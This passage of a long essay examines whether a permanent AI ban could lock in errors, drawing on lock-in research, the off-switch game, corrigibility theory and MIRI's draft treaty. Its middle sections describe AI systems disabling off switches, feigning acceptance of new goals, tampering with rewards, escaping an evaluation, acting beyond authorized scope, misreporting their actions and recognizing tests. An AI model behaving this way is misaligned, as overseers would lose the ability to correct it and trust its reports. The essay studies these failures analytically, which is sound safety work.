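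The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. If one persuasive but false argument had a 0.1 percent chance of misleading every copy at once, three copies would fail about 0.13 percent of the time, and adding more copies would never bring the figure below 0.1 percent. A commenter on the paper imagined a civilization devoted to creating pleasure, in which an AI finds a seemingly convincing argument for a method that is twice as efficient. The argument exploits a reasoning flaw that all the civilization's AIs share, and the new method produces something other than pleasure. Similarly, a shared blind spot could lead every judge in an AI ban to approve a dangerous system.

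### Closing off philosophy and research

An institution could keep its AI systems from encountering dangerous arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if a piece of information repeatedly made experienced systems disagree with fresh ones, the institution could train weak AIs to recognize it and keep it away from everyone else. The institution could refuse to investigate philosophical questions it didn't need to answer and, if powerful enough, prevent the rest of the world from investigating them. Even a set of values that would "prove to be incoherent upon philosophical reflection" could survive if nobody could reflect on them. An extremely cautious institution might also halt technological progress to avoid situations its founders hadn't considered.

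The paper expresses the hope that few institutions would want this. It also acknowledges that if everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics eventually reaches similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to think could preserve a wide variety of goals.

An AI ban leads toward the same refusal for more respectable reasons. The ban already rules out experiments that could test its assumptions. The institution could also prohibit theories of how advanced AI systems come to have goals, because they might help someone build such a system. If such a theory was also likely to persuade the institution's own AI systems to lift the ban, fear of drift would give the institution another reason to suppress it.

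The commenter who described the shared flaw also doubted that suppression would work this neatly. He asked how anyone could build a filter that reliably caught every line of reasoning likely to cause drift. He also pointed out that using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions about it, so an institution couldn't easily have technological progress without philosophical progress. The person replying said the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything that resembled ethics, but added that this seemed like a bad idea.

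The same commenter thought feasibility was the wrong thing to measure. If the only workable way to make a society permanent destroyed 99 percent of the future's potential value, he thought that would be more important to know than whether permanence was possible. This is a fair point, but it is less reassuring for an AI ban, because the people who imposed the ban might already have accepted enormous losses to avoid extinction.

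A more hopeful reply in the same discussion was that it's hard to stay wrong forever if many people have unlimited time, want to get things right, and are open-minded. The exception was people who are strongly attached to their current views, and it would also apply to an enforcer designed to resist changing its mind about AI.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and fighting off rivals solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems would keep pursuing the goal faithfully. They know of no credible objection that rules it out, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it never met an alien civilization, and they put the chance at 20 percent or more even on a cautious reading of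 the arguments.

They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. A civilization willing to give up economic growth and technological progress would find it quite easy to keep its values from changing. A permanent halt to AI already gives up much of that progress, so of the goals they discuss, it is one of the easier ones to make permanent.

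They also expect alignment to be easier for this purpose than for most others. The AI would only have to be about as capable as people, and with no competitors allowed, its makers could use slow, expensive methods of checking it. Its goals wouldn't have to match theirs exactly. A system that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant use and rarely interfered with ordinary life. That standard suits nuclear bombs better than AI, because AI has everyday uses, such as helping to run hospitals, and an enforcer with a slightly wrong definition of forbidden AI would constantly interfere with them.

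The alignment condition is awkward for supporters of a ban, many of whom want one because nobody knows how to align advanced AI. They couldn't entrust the ban to this institution until somebody had solved alignment for human-level AI, and by then the world would have had to build human-level AI and stop before building anything more powerful. An enforcer built earlier might have goals that nobody chose, and error correction would protect those goals as well as intended ones.

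### Competition between societies

Robin Hanson has objected on his blog that competition will keep the world changing. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky treats this objection as the main threat to his own argument. He writes that better technology might end aging, natural disasters and disorder, but it wouldn't obviously stop governments from attacking each other or using the threat of attack in negotiations. As Karnofsky describes Hanson's view, competition would fill the world with beings that worked almost constantly in order to survive.

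Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first developer of AI that automates research might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress. The major powers might foresee this and divide up the galaxy by agreement. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack. He thinks these are real possibilities, but he is "far from confident" and calls the topic one of the less developed parts of his work. He also takes seriously the possibility that the future stays unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way.

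Hanson's objection gives more reason to doubt that a ban would last than to doubt that a lasting ban would entrench its errors. A ban will probably fail if states still compete, because one of them will be tempted to build forbidden AI in secret. But if a ban has held everywhere for centuries, somebody must already have suppressed the competition Hanson relies on. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 review of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent experiments with advanced AI.

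Hanson has also pointed out that brain emulations might experience a thousand years for every year that ordinary people live through. An enforcer running at that speed would accumulate 200,000 years of experience during the 200-year term that Goertzel proposed, giving it far more opportunities to drift. Frequent resets would reduce the problem, but the institution would need many more of them than one running at human speed.

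In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one participant agreed that rivalry among several powers might keep any institution from becoming permanent, but still saw a non-trivial chance that a single institution would dominate or that all the rivals would agree to set up a stable compromise.

### How temporary control could become permanent

Two governments could form the dominant institution together. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and design all their military and police AI to enforce it. Each would need a way to verify that the other had done so, which would probably require much better methods of reading what an AI system is thinking. The US and China could enforce an AI ban this way without either one ruling the world. But if the treaty contained a mistake and no procedure for amending it, their own military and police AI could stop them from correcting it, even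 if both governments wanted to.

MacAskill also argues that an institution doesn't have to be permanent when it starts. A world government might secure its power for only ten years at first, but it could use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those to prepare for 40 more. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the process sustains itself depends on the risk of failure at each stage. If every stage had a 10 percent chance of failing, the institution would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved at each stage, the chance would be about 81 percent, and it would hardly fall further however long the process continued. In the second case, more than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years. That decade would therefore be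 the best opportunity to correct an error in the institution's rules, but people would then have the least experience of living under them.

The period before an institution becomes permanent might look ordinary. Officials might extend the surveillance for another term, or replace AI inspectors that had made embarrassing mistakes with better ones. Each decision would make sense by itself, but would also make the system harder for a later government to remove.

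MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects that last for a meaningful share of civilization's future. He estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases this partly on how fast he expects AI to progress. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI itself, will start within ten years.

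A successful AI ban would prevent that explosion, so these estimates don't directly apply to a world with a ban. Several technologies he expects to make power permanent, including very long human lives and settlement of other star systems, might arrive centuries later or not at all. The main exception would be the ban's own enforcer, which would need only the AI that the ban allowed.

### Leaving a way to change

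Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think stability can sometimes be good. People might want to guarantee basic human rights for a very long time, and some stability may be necessary to keep anyone from locking in terrible values. They suggest an alternative institution that allows only endorsed changes, such as those approved by democratic vote. It would use many of the same mechanisms as a rigid institution, but the stored judge would protect a procedure for making decisions, and the decisions themselves could change.

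Under an AI ban of this kind, the enforcer would stop any company or state from building forbidden AI but would lift the ban if a legitimate vote required it. The fresh copies could help because they would only have to decide whether the vote had followed the rules, which officials could check much more easily than whether lifting the ban was wise.

The institution's goals might still conflict. The paper describes an institution that wants to keep its power, obey the people, and avoid interfering with what they believe. If some new technology leads people to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of these goals. The founders of an AI ban would have to decide in advance that keeping power comes last. They would also have to tell the enforcer what to do if it suspected that a company had manipulated the voters. If the enforcer could cancel a vote on those grounds,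 it could cancel any vote it disliked.

Voting would also protect people only if voters could think for themselves. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their own children. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it could win honest elections forever without needing to spy on them. He adds that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up with views their parents didn't choose, and that people could stop this from happening, even without a dictator, if they all preferred children who agreed with them.

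The voters would also need evidence, and the endorsed procedure could provide some by including any research that didn't require building the forbidden systems.

An institution that allows change can later stop allowing it, and may then never allow it again. Karnofsky makes this point about societies in general, as do Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. If an institution had a 0.1 percent chance each year of permanently closing itself to change, the chance that it would do so within a thousand years would be about 63 percent. The founders would therefore have good reason to protect the amendment procedure more strongly than anything else, including the ban. But if they required three-quarters of all states to agree and that many never could, the states would have no way to lower the threshold.

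## The off-switch game: when a machine accepts correction

A global vote to lift an AI ban would work only if the machines enforcing the ban obeyed the vote. Yudkowsky's unlock and any later change to an AI enforcer's rules depend on the same obedience. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model that gives exact conditions under which a machine has a reason to accept correction.

### Why a goal gives a machine a reason to resist

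Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any successor it creates must be corrigible too, a condition missing from the Nanny's handover.

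Programmers can fix an ordinary program by stopping it and editing the code, but a much more capable system might anticipate this. Suppose an AI enforcer hunts for large networks, and its makers want to turn it toward the small programs that are the real danger. If they give it the new goal, it will stop fewer large networks. That is a loss by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands exactly what its makers meant. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might even pretend to accept a new goal until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

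Designers could reward the machine for shutting down whenever someone presses a button, but Soares and colleagues proved that the reward can be too small or too large. Suppose the machine expects to score 10 if nobody presses the button, and there is a 30 percent chance that somebody will. If it scores 0 for shutting down on command, its expected score is 7, so it would do better to disable the button, even if doing so reduced its score from 10 to 9. If it scores 20 for shutting down, its expected score is 13, and it could raise that to 20 by alarming people so much that they were sure to press the button. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, because the machine would expect the same score whether or not anyone pressed the button. Stuart Armstrong developed this idea under the name utility indifference.

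Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would work, though they look simpler. A machine that still gained by misleading its programmers would look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

The difficulty also appears in much more general models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a result for machines that maximize expected reward while seeing only part of their surroundings. The machine can shut down, after which it receives no reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Tampering therefore gives it more reward than shutting down.

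### The three choices

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) changed the machine's goal instead of adding rewards for shutting down. Their machine tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is, so it treats the human's decisions as evidence.

The machine is considering an action with a value of U to the human. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The human knows which it is, while the machine knows only the probabilities. It moves first and has three choices:

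- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely the machine thinks they are. Without the human, the machine could get only the better of E[U], by acting, and 0, by switching itself off. The gain from waiting is

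Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, both weighted by probability. Acting is worth G − L, waiting is worth G, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of G and L. The gain is zero only if the machine is sure that the action isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial.

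The machine has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if that decision depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, with the same probability whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the machine would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. A machine that saw its overseers as a source of random interruptions would therefore have a good reason to disable the switch.

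### A raid on a suspected laboratory

Suppose an AI enforcer suspects that a building contains a forbidden laboratory. A justified raid is worth +10 and a mistaken one −10. At even odds, raiding immediately is worth 0 on average, while waiting for the overseer's decision is worth 5, because the overseer will stop a mistaken raid and allow a justified one.

If the enforcer is 99 percent sure that the raid is justified, acting without asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. Waiting for a perfect overseer's answer is worth 9.9, so the enforcer still has a small reason to ask. But if the overseer gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.02 × 10, or about 9.7, and the enforcer raids the building without asking.

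| Enforcer's confidence that the raid is justified | Value of acting | Value of waiting, perfect overseer | Value of waiting, overseer who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

If the enforcer's confidence that it is right is p and the overseer's error rate is e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the overseer's error rate is lower than the enforcer's estimate of its own chance of being wrong.

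That is sometimes a sensible rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch. But the 99 percent is the enforcer's own estimate. If only 90 percent of its raids are justified, acting is worth 8 and waiting about 8.8. The enforcer wouldn't notice its mistake, because its calculation uses 99 percent and so favors acting.

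The enforcer would ask more often if mistaken raids did more harm. If a mistaken raid were worth −50, acting at 99 percent confidence would be worth 9.4 and waiting 9.69. The two would be equal if a mistaken raid were worth about −20. Delay would make the enforcer ask less often. Suppose smugglers moved some of the chips while the overseer was deciding, making the raid worth 2 percent less. With the original payoffs, an enforcer that was 99 percent confident would then act without asking even a perfect overseer.

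A good record would also make an enforcer less likely to consult its overseer. If it started with no idea how reliable it was, and its first n raids all turned out to be justified, a standard estimate called Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next raid is mistaken at 1/(n + 2). After 49 justified raids, that chance is below 2 percent, so the enforcer would stop consulting an overseer who errs 2 percent of the time. It would then raid the fiftieth building without asking, even if that building were the climate laboratory that draws as much power as a small town.

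### Fallible overseers and useful machines

The flat 2 percent error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In their formula, the probability that the human allows an action of value U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. An overseer who erred 2 percent of the time about raids worth 10 or −10 would err about 40 percent of the time at 1 and −1, but only about once in 2,400 cases at 20 and −20. On that assumption, the enforcer would defer most readily in the cases that matter most. Overseers of a real ban might do worse in those cases. If the suspected laboratory belonged to a powerful state, its government would lie to them and perhaps threaten them.

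For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the human is discerning. The second is the loss from being overruled if the human's decisions were unrelated to U.

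Making the machine too unsure of itself would also cause problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful to people, and that the loss grew as it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between uncertainty and usefulness. A global enforcer would choose among many buildings, companies and shipments every day, so one that sought permission for everything might overwhelm its overseers and miss real breaches.

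Later versions of the game are more realistic and reach similar conclusions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine estimates what the human wants from what the human communicates. The machine never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but with a less rational human, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, since the enforcer in the table acts without asking despite its 1 percent doubt.

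*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this kind will obey a request to shut down if a set of conditions holds. Two of them are that the human never makes the request when it isn't needed and that the machine knows what the human has observed. The overseers of an AI ban could hardly guarantee either. A government might try to stop a justified raid because it wanted to protect its own laboratory, or a mistaken raid because of secret information it couldn't share with the enforcer.

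### When the truth is not among the possibilities

In the game, the machine may be unsure about the value of an action, but its beliefs are reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the designers make a mistake in the machine's idea of what humans might want. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn.)

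In Carey's basic example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one whose value depends on something only the human knows. The risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. A properly built machine would listen to the human's recommendation. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has put a plus sign in place of a minus, and in that case the machine counts the −50 as +54. It therefore calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and since both are more than 1, it ignores the human.

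The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and reduces the average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy makes the game worth playing. Letting the human recommend a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine is sure that shutting down would forfeit a gain.

The result improves if the machine is hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can ask for the safe action and press the button if the machine disobeys. This earns 1 when the machine is sound and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a way to avoid the button, it will, and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound machine shut down too, so it is useless. A simple form of utility indifference works as long as the machine loses something by avoiding the button. If it gains even slightly, perhaps because it can use the button's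 hardware for something else, it will avoid the button.

Carey's worked cases all use the sign error, but he says that a wrong prior (the machine's starting probabilities) would cause the same problems. In an AI enforcer, a specification error would take the form of a wrong prior. Suppose the enforcer treats an overseer's refusal as advice, knows that the overseer errs 2 percent of the time, and starts out 99 percent sure that a raid is justified. One refusal raises its estimate of the chance that the raid is mistaken from 1 to about 33 percent. The raid is still worth 3.4 on average, so the enforcer would go ahead. A second, independent refusal raises the estimate to 96 percent, and the enforcer stops.

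An enforcer that started with only a one-in-a-million doubt would need four refusals. If its designers never considered that such a raid could be mistaken, and so gave that a probability of zero, no number of refusals would be enough. The enforcer would attribute each refusal to an error by its overseers.

Under the treaty against large networks, the enforcer might reasonably doubt its judgment of any building without ever questioning the rule itself. If overseers told it that a building contained a weather model, it would reconsider. If they told it that large networks were harmless and that it should look for small programs instead, it could only treat this as another human mistake. Goertzel's Nanny would have the same limitation, despite its mandate to stay open-minded.

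A trial period might not reveal the problem. Carey considers a proposal in which the machine follows instructions for a while, then acts on its own only if it can predict them accurately. He imagines a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees the human choose what looks like the same action every time, predicts this perfectly, and then performs the bad one forever. Similarly, an enforcer that classed inspectors' visits and armed raids together as "enforcement" could pass its trial by correctly predicting when its overseers would order a visit, then send armed teams to every address.

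Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify rigorously. The module would override the rest of the system even if the designers had made serious mistakes elsewhere, and the system would have no incentive to damage or ignore it. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system in the CIRL framework, though his own examples show how easily a machine can acquire an incentive to avoid the module.

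### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the designers make no programming mistake. The machine defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it can also learn by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it will learn nothing new from further corrections and have no reason to wait for them. Researchers at MIRI raised this problem, called fully updated deference, against the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

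Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It might listen when people discuss colors, but objections to the paperclips themselves wouldn't change its plan. Soares and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 about a machine designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist being switched off by people trying to stop it from drugging them.

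In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged part of the difficulty, noting that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

One reply is that a machine that had correctly learned what people value would serve them at least as well as their own corrections could. If people value having the final say, it would take that into account. Another reply is that no machine could meet the objection's standard, because a machine that reasons well about the evidence will sometimes conclude that its overseers are mistaken.

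MIRI's side can accept both points. If the machine learns the right values, losing its deference may do little harm. But if its method of interpreting people is wrong, it can become certain of the wrong answer after seeing all the evidence. Defenders of the uncertainty approach respond that this is a problem with the method of learning values, which designers have to get right anyway. Critics wanted corrigibility so that people could survive such a mistake. Both sides largely agree that uncertainty about values doesn't provide this protection by itself, but they disagree about how much that counts against the approach.

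Whether a machine enforcing an AI ban has reason to accept correction depends on what its overseers know. They know better than any machine how much it matters to them if armed inspectors enter a hospital, so an enforcer that is uncertain about this has a reason to consult them. But they may not know whether a banned design is safe, because the ban forbids the experiments needed to find out. The enforcer could remain uncertain about the design's safety for centuries and still gain nothing by waiting for their decision, because the decision would contain no information about whether the design is safe.

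### What trained systems have done

The machines in these models have goals that somebody wrote down, correctly or not. Developers of today's AI systems instead shape behavior through training, and a system can learn a goal they didn't intend even if they reward exactly the right thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

The best-known example, from 2021, involves CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it somewhere else, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level, skillfully avoiding the obstacles. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as getting the coin. An agent described in 2022 had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When paired with a companion that visited them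 in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points.

An AI enforcer could make the same kind of mistake if every forbidden laboratory in its training drills used a lot of electricity. It might learn to raid any building with high electricity use and pass every drill, and nobody would notice the error until the enforcer encountered a laboratory that used little power or a weather center that used a lot. It could likewise learn to ask permission only in situations that resembled its training.

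Developers can teach systems to stay within their instructions, as OpenAI's recent models show, but the improvement may not last. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

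Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope or telling users what it had done, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

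In the off-switch game's terms, the model acted when it should have waited. Carrying on without permission is a less serious failure than resisting a shutdown, and in some researchers' tests other models have acted to avoid being shut down or retrained. The model may not have calculated the value of waiting, since training may simply have rewarded it for finishing tasks. OpenAI had also been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is done, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that respect. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in their mathematical model ten years earlier.

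The inaccurate reports also matter because the game assumes the overseer knows what the action is worth. If an enforcer's incomplete reports raised its overseer's error rate from 2 to 10 percent, the enforcer would stop asking once it was more than 90 percent confident, instead of 98, so its own poor reporting would give it more reason to ignore people.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also saw more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, which weakens the evidence from all such tests because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

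OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because the public wasn't using it yet. GPT-6 Astra was already in service, and a replacement was ready seven weeks later. Overseers who found the same fault in a ban's AI enforcer might have only an older version to fall back on.

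## MIRI's draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

A ban enforced by people doesn't require a machine that accepts correction, but anyone who finds a mistake has to persuade governments to fix it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, specifies whose agreement each change would need. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the older arms treaties it draws on. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses and concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

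The US and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while outsiders normally could not buy chips or the machines that make them. An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, would govern the coalition. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would do the daily work.

### What the treaty would ban

Every member would promise not to build superintelligence, and to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop anyone else. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorized AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits depend on how many operations a training run uses:

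- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first submit their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

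Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Many developers have published their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so nobody could recall them all. People could keep using these models, but the treaty would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any of them.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could still run today's AI on them. Inspectors would watch through cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check it. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

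Finding all the chips would be difficult. The treaty gives members 120 days to register and move every covered cluster, but MIRI's timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. MIRI also thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden data center with 100,000 of them could exceed the treaty's upper limit on training compute in under three hours.

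MIRI considered retiring all existing AI chips. Factories would replace them within about a year, so the coalition would also have to close the factories. After that, a rogue state might need a decade or more to build its own factories. MIRI decided against this because the chips have many harmless uses and it thinks inspectors can monitor them.

The treaty also restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training one model across many separate sites. If somebody learned to do distributed training well, ten garages with 16 chips each could reach the upper limit in about ten weeks. Members couldn't fund, teach, publish or host banned research, though work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors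 in some organizations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but millions of people know the basics.

If a member suspected a secret laboratory, it could request a challenge inspection, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practicable, and stop once the danger had passed.

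### Why the limits would have to keep falling

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. To restrict AI's abilities as tightly as before, the coalition would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate. The limit would fall from the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three, and 0.2 after four. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after four years the limit would apply to some home computers.

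Over the same period, the upper limit on training would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins today. If the coalition did not lower its limits, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They accept a ban on research, which they say is normally a bad idea, partly to avoid needing such surveillance. Their second reason is that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by Ho's estimate, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Their third is that researchers might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than today's neural networks, and the treaty's limits on chips would then do little to prevent it.

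The threefold rate is fairly well supported for what Ho measured, which was mostly the first and longest stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho's study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, citing a 2024 study.

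However, developers now improve their models a great deal in later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes those stages and estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant considered this an overestimate, and the Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah agreed that threefold was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence shows the computation needed falling several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates nearly tenfold.

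| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the 16-chip limit would reach 0.2 of a chip | Time until a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The faster rates are probably the better guide to the first years of a ban, because a secret project could use every stage of training, but they are a worse guide to later years. Developers who are catching up know their goal is achievable and can often learn from the leader's model, but under a ban there would be no new leader to learn from.

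A cap on computation might also slow the algorithmic progress that would undermine it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments to suggest that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023: replacing an older design with transformers, and rebalancing the size of models against the amount of training data. Both changes save more computation in larger training runs. If progress depends on larger runs, it could slow once the coalition stopped runs from growing.

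Epoch AI suggests that better training data could instead explain most of the improvement. The treaty's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, so the coalition could regulate this in monitored runs. It would have more trouble regulating people who trained small models on better data, since they wouldn't have to report their training.

Under any of these explanations, a ban that lasted decades would have to stop nearly all progress. The chip limit would stay above 0.2 of a chip for 30 years only if the computation needed fell by a factor of no more than 1.16 a year. At a rate of 3-fold a year, it would fall by that factor in less than two months. The coalition would therefore need both a very effective research ban and frequent changes to its limits.

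It would get some of the evidence for those changes by testing models trained within the limits. But the tests would mostly show what approved techniques could do, so they might miss a secret breakthrough. The authors also warn that new ways of prompting an old model could make it much more capable without further training.

### Which errors the members could correct

Either the US or China could stop almost any correction. The Executive Council needs consensus for all its decisions, and each member may veto changes proposed by the technical body. Keeping the council small makes changes easier. If each member had an 80 percent chance of supporting a needed correction and decided independently, a council of two would adopt it 64 percent of the time, and a council of five only 33 percent. But this calculation doesn't apply to a member that gains from an error, because that member would veto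 the correction every time. In the 1990s, a single veto could likewise keep the UN sanctions on Iraq in place.

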